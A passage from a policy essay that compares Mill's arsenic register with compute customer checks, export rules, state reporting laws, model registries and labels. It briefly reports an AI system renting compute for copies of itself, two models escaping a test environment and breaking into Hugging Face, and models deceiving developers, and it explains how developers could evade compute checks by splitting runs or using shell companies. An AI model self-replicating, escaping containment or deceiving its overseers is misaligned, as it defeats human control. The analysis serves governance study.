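5. The provider reports any customer that fits a "high-risk" profile to the government. Warning signs include owners in a country of concern, and a request for far more compute than today's leading models need.
6. The provider keeps watching for changes, such as a customer who said it would run a finished model but seems to be training a new one.

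Smaller customers would face none of this. The provider would cut off a customer that reached the threshold without completing the check, and might also cut off one that could not explain where its money came from. The government could order a provider to stop serving anyone who broke the rules. Egan and Heim also wanted organisations on the Entity List to need a licence to rent compute above the threshold. This is an American list of foreign bodies that need a licence to receive controlled goods.

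The scheme is therefore a register for most large customers and a licence for a few, but it could easily become a licence for all of them. Egan and Heim suggest that, if the government made AI companies' voluntary safety promises compulsory, the provider could check that a customer was keeping them before letting it use the chips. The provider would then be judging the customer's behaviour, which Mill did not ask druggists to do.

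Mill's register and the compute scheme record similar things.

| Mill's entry | Egan and Heim's equivalent | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Exact time of sale | Use over the whole rental | Fuller, since the "sale" can last for weeks |
| Name and address | Company name, registered office and tax number, with directors and board members; for key staff and owners, also birth date, nationality, home address and identity number | Much fuller |
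| Quality and quantity | Type of chip and number of chip-hours | Close |
| Stated purpose | A general description of the purpose | Close, and just as hard to verify |
| A third person, when there is no prescription | None, though the provider consults official registries | A gap |

The lack of a witness matters less when the buyer is a company than when it is a stranger in a shop, because a company has papers that a provider can check. But a registry can confirm only that the company exists, not that the person using the account works for it. Egan and Heim also mention that an AI system might try to rent compute for copies of itself. Requiring every customer to be a genuine legal entity would at least make that harder.

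Mill's druggist also could not take arsenic back once the customer had left the shop. A cloud company keeps the chips and sells their use by the hour, so it can cut off a customer in the middle of a run. Egan and Heim consider this a major advantage over controls on chip exports. It also means that an entry in the compute register, unlike one in Mill's, can lead to action before any harm occurs, if someone reads it in time.

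### What a provider would see

Suppose a developer plans a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, about a fifth of the compute used to train Grok 4, on chips that can do 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips are sometimes idle until data arrives, so assume they average 40% of their top speed.

10²⁶ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours.

On 100,000 chips, the run takes about 29 days and costs $139 million at an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour. Any provider would notice an order this large. Egan and Heim point out that customers usually negotiate such purchases with a sales team, and that chips are scarce enough that large customers have to request them in advance.

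The provider would find it harder to say exactly when the developer crossed a threshold, because it knows the hours worked and top speed of the chips but not how efficiently the developer used them. If it assumes 40% of top speed and the developer manages 50%, the run finishes after 56 million chip-hours, just as the 80% warning goes off. If it assumes full speed, it will count 10²⁶ operations when the run is only 40% complete. Assuming full speed is more cautious and works better here, since checking a large customer too early does little harm.

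The provider also cannot tell which hours belong to the final training run. Egan and Heim estimate that developing a model may take two to four times as much compute as training it, because developers try things out and start again. A customer could therefore cross a 10²⁶ threshold while developing a model whose final training run needs only a quarter of that.

They argue that providers should not look at a customer's code or data to settle such questions. Some cloud companies sell "confidential" computing, which makes this technically impossible. The provider can still see which chips the customer ordered and how they are connected, both of which tend to differ between training a model and running one. This is weak evidence of purpose, but it is more than a druggist had when a customer said the poison was for rats.

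### Splitting, shell companies and resale

When American banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, some customers divided their money into smaller amounts across several days or accounts, a trick known as "structuring". Congress made this a crime. A developer could divide a training run in the same way to stay below the threshold for an identity check.

Suppose the threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP, which every provider takes to mean 69 million chip-hours.

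| How the developer rents the chips | Share of the threshold each provider or account shows |
|---|---|
| One provider, 100,000 chips for 29 days | 100% |
| Two providers, 50,000 chips each for 29 days | 50%, which just reaches the first warning |
| Three providers at once, about 33,000 chips each for 29 days | 33%, no warning |
| Three providers in turn, 100,000 chips each for about 10 days | 33%, no warning |
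| Five shell companies at one provider, 20,000 chips each for 29 days | 20%, no warning |

Using several providers at once is awkward, because chips that train one model together need fast connections. Egan and Heim expect developers to prefer a single large cluster for this reason. A developer can avoid the problem by using the providers in turn, saving the half-trained weights at the first and continuing at the next. Moving the work would take some time, but no provider would see more than a third of the training run. The shell companies are probably easier to catch, because they would have to ask the provider to link their chips together, and unrelated customers have no reason to want that.

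To notice a project split across several providers, the providers would have to combine their records. They would need to know each large customer's real owner and the chip type, chip-hours and dates of each rental, and someone would have to add up the totals. A list of shared customers would not be enough, since many honest companies rent from more than one provider. The dates matter because rentals that overlap or follow one another closely are more likely to belong to the same project.

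Egan and Heim recommend that providers share information, but they warn that American competition law may restrict what rivals can tell each other. They are somewhat encouraged by the government's earlier statement that companies could properly share information about cyber threats. Private set intersection would also help, because it lets two companies find the names on both their lists without revealing the rest.

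None of this would work if the shell companies appeared to have different owners. Egan and Heim would have providers identify everyone who controls a customer or owns at least a quarter of it, but a determined developer could recruit people to pose as the owners, much as methamphetamine producers recruited people to buy cold medicine. This would be harder with compute, because a recruit in a pharmacy needed only $7, while each of three front companies in the example would have to spend about $46 million without anyone asking where the money came from.

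A reseller causes a different problem, because it may rent 100,000 chips under its own name and then sublet them in small lots or all to one customer. The provider's record is then accurate but does not identify the user. Egan and Heim would have the provider look into such subletting where relevant. Resellers also need to keep their own records, because a single careless reseller can hide a customer.

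A company that uses its own data centre instead of renting computing power would not appear in any cloud company's records. Egan and Heim leave open whether their scheme should cover chip sellers and companies that use their own chips. A register of chip owners, updated at each resale like government car registers, would fill part of this gap. It could show who had collected 100,000 chips, but not what they were using them for.

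Such a register would also help officials find the businesses that ought to be checking customers. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide have enough power for a large training run, but only a minority contain AI chips, and nobody knows exactly how many. The Arsenic Act had a similar weakness, since almost any village shop could sell arsenic and no official had a list of the sellers.

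Enforcement would matter as much as it did with arsenic. Egan and Heim write that American regulators did not enforce the reporting rules for banks between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. After the government fined the Bank of Boston $500,000, reports increased sharply and customers became more evasive.

### The cost to lawful customers

The scheme easily passes the first half of Mill's double test, as long as it applies only to the largest customers. They have already given their bank most of the information, and they have to negotiate with the provider anyway. Egan and Heim put the cost of training GPT-4 at about $50 million. If the identity check cost a developer $50,000, which seems like a high estimate, it would add 0.1% to that cost.

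The same check would be absurd for a student who rents one chip for a weekend. A universal rule can also be expensive. Banks have to check nearly everybody, and Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022, or roughly $120 for each person in the country. That figure covers much more than identity checks, so it does not predict what a compute rule would cost, but it suggests that without the threshold, the scheme would become a material impediment. Egan and Heim would accept a light check for everyone below the threshold, with the full investigation only above it.

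The scheme does less well on the second half. Training a huge model on one company's chips without leaving a record would be very hard, and splitting the work among several companies to avoid detection would be fairly hard if they shared their records. But Egan and Heim acknowledge that some smaller models already raise concerns about chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and lowering the threshold to include them would collect too much information to be useful. They also leave aside most questions about running finished models. The register would be a considerable obstacle to secretly training a very large model, but not to most other ways of misusing AI.

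### The American proposal of 2024

In January 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that administers export controls, proposed a broader scheme than Egan and Heim's. BIS's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) was meant to carry out a January 2021 executive order on malicious cyber activity, so it began from a concern about hackers renting American servers.

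Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024) describes a proposed rule that would require American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report when those customers used their services to train large AI models. The Secretary of Commerce could exempt some providers and impose conditions or prohibitions on customers from certain foreign jurisdictions, so the proposal combined a register with a power to exclude.

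The Commerce Department's proposed identity checks would have applied to foreign customers no matter how little computing power they rented. They would probably have affected Americans too, because a provider cannot tell which customers are foreign without asking all of them for information. Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* notes that the proposal also covered services such as domain name resolution, which turns a website's name into a numerical address and has very little to do with training AI. Providers would have needed audits and government approval of their checking procedures, and would have risked civil and criminal penalties.

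A large cloud company can spread these costs over more customers than a small one can. i2Coalition's *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) responded to the proposal on behalf of cloud, hosting and domain companies, most of them small or medium-sized. Some small providers might have found it cheaper to stop serving foreigners, much as better druggists gave up selling arsenic. Lawful customers would then have lost access that the rule itself allowed.

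BIS does not seem to have finalized the proposal yet. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, lists it as not yet enacted, based on a copy from March 2025.

Customer checks returned in January 2026 as part of a licence, so a buyer still needs permission even if it keeps perfect records. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how the bureau reviews applications to export certain chips to China. According to the Federal Register, the company receiving the chips must use "rigorous" know-your-customer (KYC) procedures to stop unauthorised people from using them remotely.

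### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Until recently, a Chinese company that could not buy advanced American chips could rent them in another country. According to an alert from the law firm Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that export controls did not cover renting out computing power. Egan and Heim pointed out this gap in 2023. They recommended watching large customers but opposed a complete ban on Chinese access, because they thought a ban would drive customers to other suppliers.

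BIS went further with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to export advanced chips to an overseas data centre if the exporter knows that the data centre will supply a significant amount of compute to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, counts more than 20 such countries, including China, Iran and North Korea.

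The rule also applies to chips already abroad. If a data centre in Malaysia bought its chips for local customers and later starts renting many of them to a Chinese company, it needs a licence. Data centres that were already serving such companies have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to get one. BIS says it will consider each application on its merits.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. The chip in the earlier example would score 16,000 with 16-bit numbers, so about 750 of them would reach the threshold. At 40% use, 750 chips would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. The licence requirement therefore starts at far fewer chips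 than a leading training run uses.

Linked data centres count as one for this purpose. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the chips that serve Chinese and other affected customers. A Chinese company could apparently rent 700 chips from each of ten unconnected operators without any operator needing a licence. For training models, those chips would be a poor substitute for one large cluster, but they could run finished models well.

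Like know-your-customer (KYC) checks, the rule requires chip sellers and data centres to investigate who owns their customers. The result determines whether government permission is needed. Recording the customer's name and purpose does not make the sale lawful, so the rule is a licensing requirement rather than a register.

Another provision comes closer to a register. BIS now requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where it sees a higher risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the seller reports the transaction. Two data centres in Singapore could therefore order the same chips, and the American-owned one would need only a report while the other would need a licence.

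### Excluding buyers by headquarters

The remote-access rule treats a whole class of buyers as suspect, as did the clause on women buying arsenic that Mill protested in 1851. A Chinese-owned company in Singapore that wants 2,000 chips to study medical scans faces the same requirement as one that designs weapons, even if it has done nothing to deserve suspicion.

Mill's concern for buyers extended beyond the British, since he also objected to the ban on importing opium into China. However, that ban restricted what people could bring into China, and Mill did not say that a foreign government had to supply the buyers. Most customers under the American rule also have a weaker claim to liberty because they are companies engaged in trade.

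BIS defends the rule on national security grounds. It argues that companies in these countries could use advanced AI in ways that help military and intelligence work, including cyber-espionage and the development of weapons of mass destruction. A defender can add that a buyer's good intentions may not remove the risk, because a government might later order the company to hand over its model or compute.

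The best argument against relying on a register here is that it deters only people within reach of punishment. An American court can do little to a laboratory in China, and even less to the Chinese army. A cloud company's records may prove what happened, but they will not lead to a conviction, and the trained model will already exist.

This reply justifies treating some foreign customers differently, but it does not fully justify using headquarters to decide which ones. The location of a company's headquarters is some evidence of which government can give it orders, whereas being a woman is almost no evidence that someone will poison her husband. But headquarters are still a rough guide, because an openly Chinese hospital company needs a licence above the threshold, while a hostile customer that hides its owners behind a company in another country may not appear to need one.

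BIS has also shown that it can distinguish between uses. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which suggest products in online shops or posts on social media, because BIS thinks they do not pose the same threat. If a Chinese retailer can have thousands of chips for recommending products, it is hard to see why a Chinese hospital could not, on similar conditions, have them for reading scans.

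Egan and Heim's use of the Entity List is easier to reconcile with Mill. The list names particular organisations, so it resembles his special restriction on a person convicted of drunken violence, although no court has convicted the listed organisations. The headquarters rule would come closer to Mill's position if BIS used its case-by-case review to approve ordinary civilian customers quickly. If BIS refuses nearly all of them, the licence requirement will be a prohibition for them, and lawful customers will lose the access Mill wanted to protect.

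### Verifying the users of powerful models

Most people who might misuse AI will use a model that someone else has trained rather than rent 100,000 chips, so the seller they deal with is an AI company. Some of these companies now verify a user's identity before giving access to a model's strongest abilities in cybersecurity or biology.

An AI company that runs its own model can often learn more about a customer's purpose than a cloud company can, because the customer has to tell the model what to do. A DNA supplier has a similar advantage. But the request may not reveal the customer's intention. Someone who asks a model to find a flaw in a hospital's software may be employed to fix it or planning to extort the hospital.

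An identity check that only requires users to prove who they are and state a purpose works like Mill's register, but asks for slightly more information. If users have to show that a suitable employer or laboratory backs them, the check is much closer to the medical certificate that Mill rejected. A researcher at a large security firm could easily meet that requirement, but an equally skilled and honest freelancer would find it difficult, as would students and people whose documents the company cannot verify.

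Suppose 10,000 people apply and ten of them are criminals. A quick identity check wrongly rejects 1% of the honest applicants, or about 100 people. A two-week review of employers and purposes stops eight of the criminals but wrongly rejects 10% of the honest applicants, or 999 people, which is about 125 for each criminal stopped. These figures are invented, but a ratio like this could be reasonable if each criminal might help start an epidemic, and would be hard to defend if the worst likely result were a few stolen passwords.

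Delay can also do harm in cybersecurity, because a defender who waits two weeks for access leaves a flaw open for two weeks. A criminal who has stolen a verified account avoids the wait, so a slow check may burden lawful users more than criminals, the reverse of what Mill wanted. But a refusal is less complete than a druggist's if the rejected applicant can still use the ordinary version of the model.

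Verification probably does better on detection. An AI company that keeps a record of requests may be able to show what a verified user did, which the poison book could not do in Madeleine Smith's case. Such records raise serious privacy questions and would be useless against someone who had bought another person's account. A careful criminal could also split a harmful project into innocent-looking questions for several companies, which would notice only if they compared their records.

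The companies themselves decide whom to refuse, and an applicant may have no way to learn why or to challenge the decision. To judge whether the checks are a material impediment, outsiders would need to know how many applicants each company refuses, how long the others wait, and how often refusals prove mistaken. Companies could publish these figures without identifying any user.

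## Reporting thresholds, model registries and labels

An authority learns nothing from customer checks about a developer that trains models in its own data centre. A reporting duty can fill this gap, because the developer has to describe its work no matter who owns the chips.

### How a reporting duty works

Suppose a company with $2 billion in annual revenue and customers in Europe, California and New York plans a training run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The run starts on 1 March 2027, lasts 100 days and uses 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day.

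The European Union's AI Act has the earliest trigger. *Art 51* presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, which this run does after five days. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the company to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. According to a preamble to the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52*, developers can know this before training ends because they allocate compute in advance. A company that reserved its chips in January would probably have to notify the Commission before the run began.

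New York's rule applies to the developer more than to the training run. Under the text on the New York State Senate's website, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate such a model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The company therefore needs to file one before March.

California does not require notice of the training run. The company must publish its safety framework and, normally every three months, send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. It must also publish a transparency report when it releases the model, so the public may learn nothing about a model it never releases.

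| | US order of 2023 | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 10²⁶ FLOP, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Same as California |
| Who receives reports | Commerce Department | European Commission | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
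| When the authority first hears | Before or during training | Within two weeks of crossing the line or knowing that the model will | No notice of a run | When the developer registers |
| Deadline for serious incidents | None | Without undue delay | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Status in December 2026 | Revoked | In force | In force | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

### The American order and what followed it

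President Biden's executive order of October 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law about supplies for national defence. Companies had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, their protection of model weights, and their safety test results. Anyone who owned a very large computing cluster had to report it too. The order gave the department no power to refuse a model, so it was not a licensing system.

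In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed making the reports quarterly. It expected the rule to cover at most 15 companies and to take them about 5,000 hours a year in total, or at least 333 hours each. At an assumed $150 an hour, that is about $50,000 a year for a company that might spend hundreds of millions on one model. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the bureau had finished the rule.

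Congress has not replaced it. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in September 2025 would have gone further by barring developers from deploying advanced models unless they took part in a federal testing programme. Both state laws leave room for a future federal system. If the federal government adopts incident-reporting rules at least as strict as the state's, the state office may let developers follow the federal rules instead. New York would still ask for copies of the reports.

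### California and New York

AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) gives the full text of the law, which defines two tiers of developer. Anyone who uses more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train a general model is a "frontier developer" and must publish a transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents. A frontier developer whose group earned more than $500 million in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer" and must also publish its safety framework, follow it, and summarise its risk assessments.

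New York began with a stricter law. According to AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), the version enacted in December 2025 also prohibited deployments that posed a risk of critical harm. The amended Act dropped that prohibition, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* says New York and California now require identical frameworks and transparency reports. Developers can therefore use the same documents in both states, which keeps costs down.

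The amendment also changed which developers count as large. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025) explains that the legislature's first version covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models. The amended version uses revenue instead. This seems like a step backwards for a law about dangerous models, because a start-up that raises $5 billion and spends most of it on training, but has nothing to sell yet, would have been large under the old test and is not under the new one.

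Both laws impose duties on developers below the revenue line, but their penalty clauses apply only to large frontier developers. The penalties are up to $1 million per violation in California and up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York. A small developer that hides an incident breaks the law, but the attorney general cannot seek a penalty under either clause. By contrast, the Arsenic Act's fine, which hardly anyone paid, applied to every seller.

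Illinois has passed a similar law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this approach, arguing that AI changes faster than detailed rules can. California may already be moving beyond this approach. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered new safety rules that revive parts of a bill he vetoed two years earlier, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). In November his office announced next steps on mandatory standards in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

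### What the reports are good for

A poison book could help the police catch a poisoner, but a developer's report contains very little information about the people who use its model. If someone uses the model to attack a hospital, knowing that it took 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train will not help anyone find the attacker. Reports can expose a careless or dishonest developer, which is worthwhile, but Mill proposed his register for a different purpose.

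Bentham's idea of a "statistic" use for preappointed evidence fits better. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence about AI risks that lawmakers can use later. Singer and colleagues argue that officials must otherwise choose between acting early, with rules that may not work, and waiting until serious harm has happened. Mill could accept this aim, since he judged institutions by their effects, but it needs its own justification. A register meant to inform policy should produce useful information, whether or not it deters anybody.

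The narrow definition of an incident makes that harder. Under both state laws, a critical safety incident usually involves death, bodily injury or a catastrophe. A catastrophe means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. A model's deception of its developer also counts, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

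A case from July 2026 seems to fall outside California's definition. Gao (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that OpenAI confirmed two of its models had got out of a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. Nobody died, and the intrusion doesn't seem to meet any other part of California's definition unless the models deceived OpenAI in the way the law describes. Singer and colleagues also say that California needs to make sure the government gets enough information on serious incidents.

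Reports are also useless if nobody reads them, as with the arsenic books. European officials can now demand documents, examine models, order changes and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained these powers, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler, 2026). The unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff that summer, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That may be enough to read the notices, but testing dozens of models thoroughly is much more work.

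The public will see less, because California and New York both exempt incident reports from their public records laws and will publish only anonymised totals. California's first annual report is due on 1 January 2027 and New York's a year later, so outsiders cannot yet tell how often developers report incidents. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed account of a security failure could help attackers.

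### Registries that can refuse and registries that cannot

Most lists of AI developers or systems are registers in Mill's sense, but a few are licences with a milder name.

New York registers AI developers rather than individual models. The state opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, and Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) notes that neither the law nor the announcement names any covered company. Each developer files a statement giving its names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and renews it every two years or when something important changes. The state publishes a list of the developers that have filed.

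The Act bars large developers from operating without filing, as a licensing law would, but it gives officials no grounds for rejecting a complete statement. A developer can therefore always comply by telling the truth and paying its share of the office's costs. The weakness is that the office decides what information the form must contain, so it could delay a developer by repeatedly asking for more, without ever refusing a statement.

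The penalty for not registering is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. That is about 0.07% of the revenue of the smallest company the rule covers, though other penalties may apply. The companies' share of the office's costs could matter more. Fingerlakes1.com's *New York plans November registration push for large AI developers* (2026) reports that the governor's September announcement did not include the amount companies would owe. If the office cost $10 million a year and eight companies split it equally, each would pay $1.25 million, or at most 0.25% of its revenue. A charge of that size would be a serious obstacle for a university laboratory, though not for these companies, which is a good reason not to extend it to smaller developers.

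The EU's database of high-risk systems covers AI in areas such as hiring, education and credit. Registration depends on how a system is used, not on the amount of compute. A provider enters its own system, with its purpose and contact details, before putting it on the market. Officials do not approve the entries, most of which will be public. The rules for these systems were due to apply in August 2026, but a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2027. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

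The negotiators also argued about systems that belong to a listed area but that the provider judges not to be high-risk. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that the original Act required providers to register these systems too, and that the Commission proposed to drop the requirement. Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* lists changes to registration in the version that the Council adopted in June. Registering these systems seems well worth the small trouble, because a provider has an interest in deciding that its hiring software is not high-risk, and without an entry nobody else would know that there was a decision to check.

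China's filing system for generative AI works like a licence. Since August 2023, a company offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion has had to pass a security assessment and file with the internet regulator. Under a 2024 technical standard, a model should refuse at least 95% of the test questions it is supposed to refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The regulator had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024. A company whose model fails cannot lawfully offer it to the public, so it needs permission, just as Mill's buyer would have needed a doctor's certificate. Services built on a model that has already passed go through a lighter procedure, which is closer to a register.

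The United States has no national model registry, though Gillian Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly called for one covering large models in 2023. *AI Model Registries* (2024), by Elliot McKernon and colleagues, suggested that a registry record a model's design, size, training compute and data, and possibly its safety test results. Developers already have most of this information.

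| List | What it covers | Can an official refuse entry? |
|---|---|---|
| New York's register | Large developers | The Act gives no grounds for it |
| EU high-risk database | Systems for sensitive uses | No, the provider makes the entry |
| China's filing system | Generative AI services for the public | Yes |
| Proposed American registry | Large models | It depends on the statute |

Test results are the entry most likely to turn a proposed registry into a licensing scheme. A developer that only has to state its results can release a model even if they are bad, but if an official must first be satisfied with them, the developer needs permission. Congress could prevent a registry from gradually becoming a licensing scheme by providing that a complete form counts as registration on the day it arrives. If it prefers to require a licence for some models, it should say so and set out the grounds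 for refusal.

### Labels and model documentation

Mill wanted labels on poison because no buyer can wish not to know the danger. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, proposed a similar practice for AI, in which short documents describe what a model is for and how well it works for different groups of people. Many developers now publish something like this.

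SB 53 makes documentation compulsory for frontier models, and a developer can use its existing model card to comply. The basic transparency report must give a website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses, and any restrictions on use, but it does not have to mention any danger. Only large developers must also summarize the catastrophic risks they looked for and what they found. A smaller developer's report could therefore resemble a poison label that gives the druggist's address and directions for use but no warning.

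A warning about a model is also less useful to the buyer than one about arsenic. Arsenic may kill the person who mistakes it for flour, so a label gives that person a reason to be careful, but the catastrophic risks in a model card are mostly risks to other people. Mill's argument does apply to a hospital choosing software, which would want to know that a model invents medical facts. But a warning that a model is good at cyberattacks will not deter someone who wants help with one, and might even be why they choose it.

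In 1851 the Earl of Carlisle refused to list other poisons in the arsenic bill for fear of advertising them. The state laws deal with the same worry by letting developers remove details to protect public safety, security or trade secrets. Developers must keep the full version for five years and, where it is safe to do so, say what kind of information they removed and why. This is sensible, although a company could use "security" to hide an embarrassing result.

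Since 2 August 2026, European law has required chatbots to tell users that they are talking to an AI, and AI-made or altered images, video and audio to carry clear labels and computer-readable marks, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Gao adds that providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December to add the computer-readable marks.

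This label is for the person who sees the picture, who may have had no part in making it. Mill would probably have little objection, since the label is a precaution against fraud and the viewer of a faked video is unlikely to want to be deceived. Honest companies will mark their pictures, but someone who wants to deceive viewers may be able to run an open-weight model at home and switch the marking off. If people come to assume that unmarked pictures are genuine, the label could even help the deceiver.

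### Copies that nobody sells

A farmer who has used up his arsenic on rats has to go back to the druggist and sign again to get more. A poisoner who gives half a packet to a friend has only half left. The register therefore gives a fair idea of who has arsenic and how much, at least where sellers fill it in properly.

Open weights are different, because someone who gives away a copy still has the original, and neither person needs to go back to the developer. Suppose a developer records the first 1,000 people to download a model, and each person who has it passes it to one new person a month. After five months 32,000 people have a copy, and the register lists about 3% of them. When a second-hand chip is sold, the previous owner no longer has it, so a chip register can follow each chip from one owner to the next.

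In 2023 Meta released its LLaMA model only to researchers who applied for access. This was stricter than a register, because Meta could refuse applicants. About a week later somebody posted the weights on the forum 4chan, where anyone could download them. Meta's list of approved applicants was then no longer a full record of who had the model.

A list of a model's first recipients would burden every honest person who downloaded the model from the official site, while a criminal could get an unregistered copy elsewhere. The list therefore fails both of Mill's conditions, though the burden on each person is small. It might still help in the first few days after release, or if each recipient got a slightly different copy that investigators could trace.

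It makes more sense to record the publisher. Large open models have far fewer developers than users, and a developer can state in a transparency report what it tested before an irreversible release. SB 53 handles this reasonably well, because its definition of "deploy" includes letting other people copy a model. A label also works better than a register here, because anyone who copies the weights can copy the model card too.

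People who modify the model afterwards are mostly not covered by either state law. Removing a model's safeguards may take a tiny fraction of the compute used to train it, and people count as frontier developers only if they have used, or intend to use, more than 10²⁶ FLOP. This threshold protects thousands of harmless hobbyists, but it also means that the version of a model most useful to a criminal may come from someone with no duty to report anything.

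The very largest open models are harder to use in secret. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 500 gigabytes at half a byte per parameter, so running it would take at least seven chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Many users would have to rent these chips, and the cloud company's customer records might show who they were. Running a smaller model on a home computer leaves no such record.

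### Whether FLOP can stand in for danger

Arsenic is itself dangerous and a chemist can test for it, whereas a FLOP count is only a rough proxy for what a model can do. *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), by the computer scientist Sara Hooker, argues that this relationship is so uncertain and changes so fast that current thresholds are likely to fail.

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model released in December 2024, is a good example. A standard estimate multiplies six operations by the number of parameters that the model uses for each token, or piece of a word, and by the number of tokens in its training data:

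6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

That is a third of the EU's threshold and about a thirtieth of California's. In January 2025 the company released DeepSeek-R1, which it built from V3 with some further training. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and programming tests. A European official relying on FLOP alone would have missed one of the most capable open models at the time.

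Developers also keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the training compute needed for a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that first needs 10²⁶ FLOP would need 10²⁵ a little over two years later. The first developer to reach it has to report, but a later developer whose model has the same ability may not be required to.

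Running models has become cheaper even faster. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1,000 today would cost about $77 in a year and $6 in two. The cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell much faster, from about 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents in under 18 months. These figures don't directly show how much compute it takes to train a model. They matter for thresholds because a model that only a large company could afford to use for some harmful task may soon be cheap enough for almost anyone, while its training compute stays the same.

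A user can also get more from a model by spending more compute when it runs. Suppose a model finds a working way into a computer system on 5% of its attempts, and the attacker can check each one. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%.

The state thresholds count the compute used for the original training and for later changes to the model, such as fine-tuning, but not the compute used to run it. A model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP therefore stays below the threshold however long it runs.

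The later laws also leave a gap for specialised models. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute released in 2025, was trained on DNA from many species using roughly 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Biden's order would have covered it because the order set a lower threshold for biological models. The later laws have no such threshold, and they apply to models with a wide range of uses, which a DNA model may not have.

Still, the main advantage of a threshold is that it leaves most people alone. A student, a hospital or a small company can tell without hiring a lawyer that it is far below 10²⁶ FLOP. One stated aim of SB 53 is for the law to track the most advanced systems without "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". Testing every new model for dangerous abilities would be more accurate, but it would impose costs on thousands of harmless developers. Mill objected to the universal certificate for the same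 reason.

A developer can also calculate a model's training compute, in FLOP, before training starts, whereas it can only guess what the model will be able to do. Outsiders can then roughly check the figure against the chips the developer used. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, therefore defends compute thresholds as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, but not to determine what the developer must do about them. This seems right for a reporting duty. A mistaken report takes a large company a few hundred hours at most, so the threshold does not need to be very accurate. A ban based on the same number would be much harder to justify.

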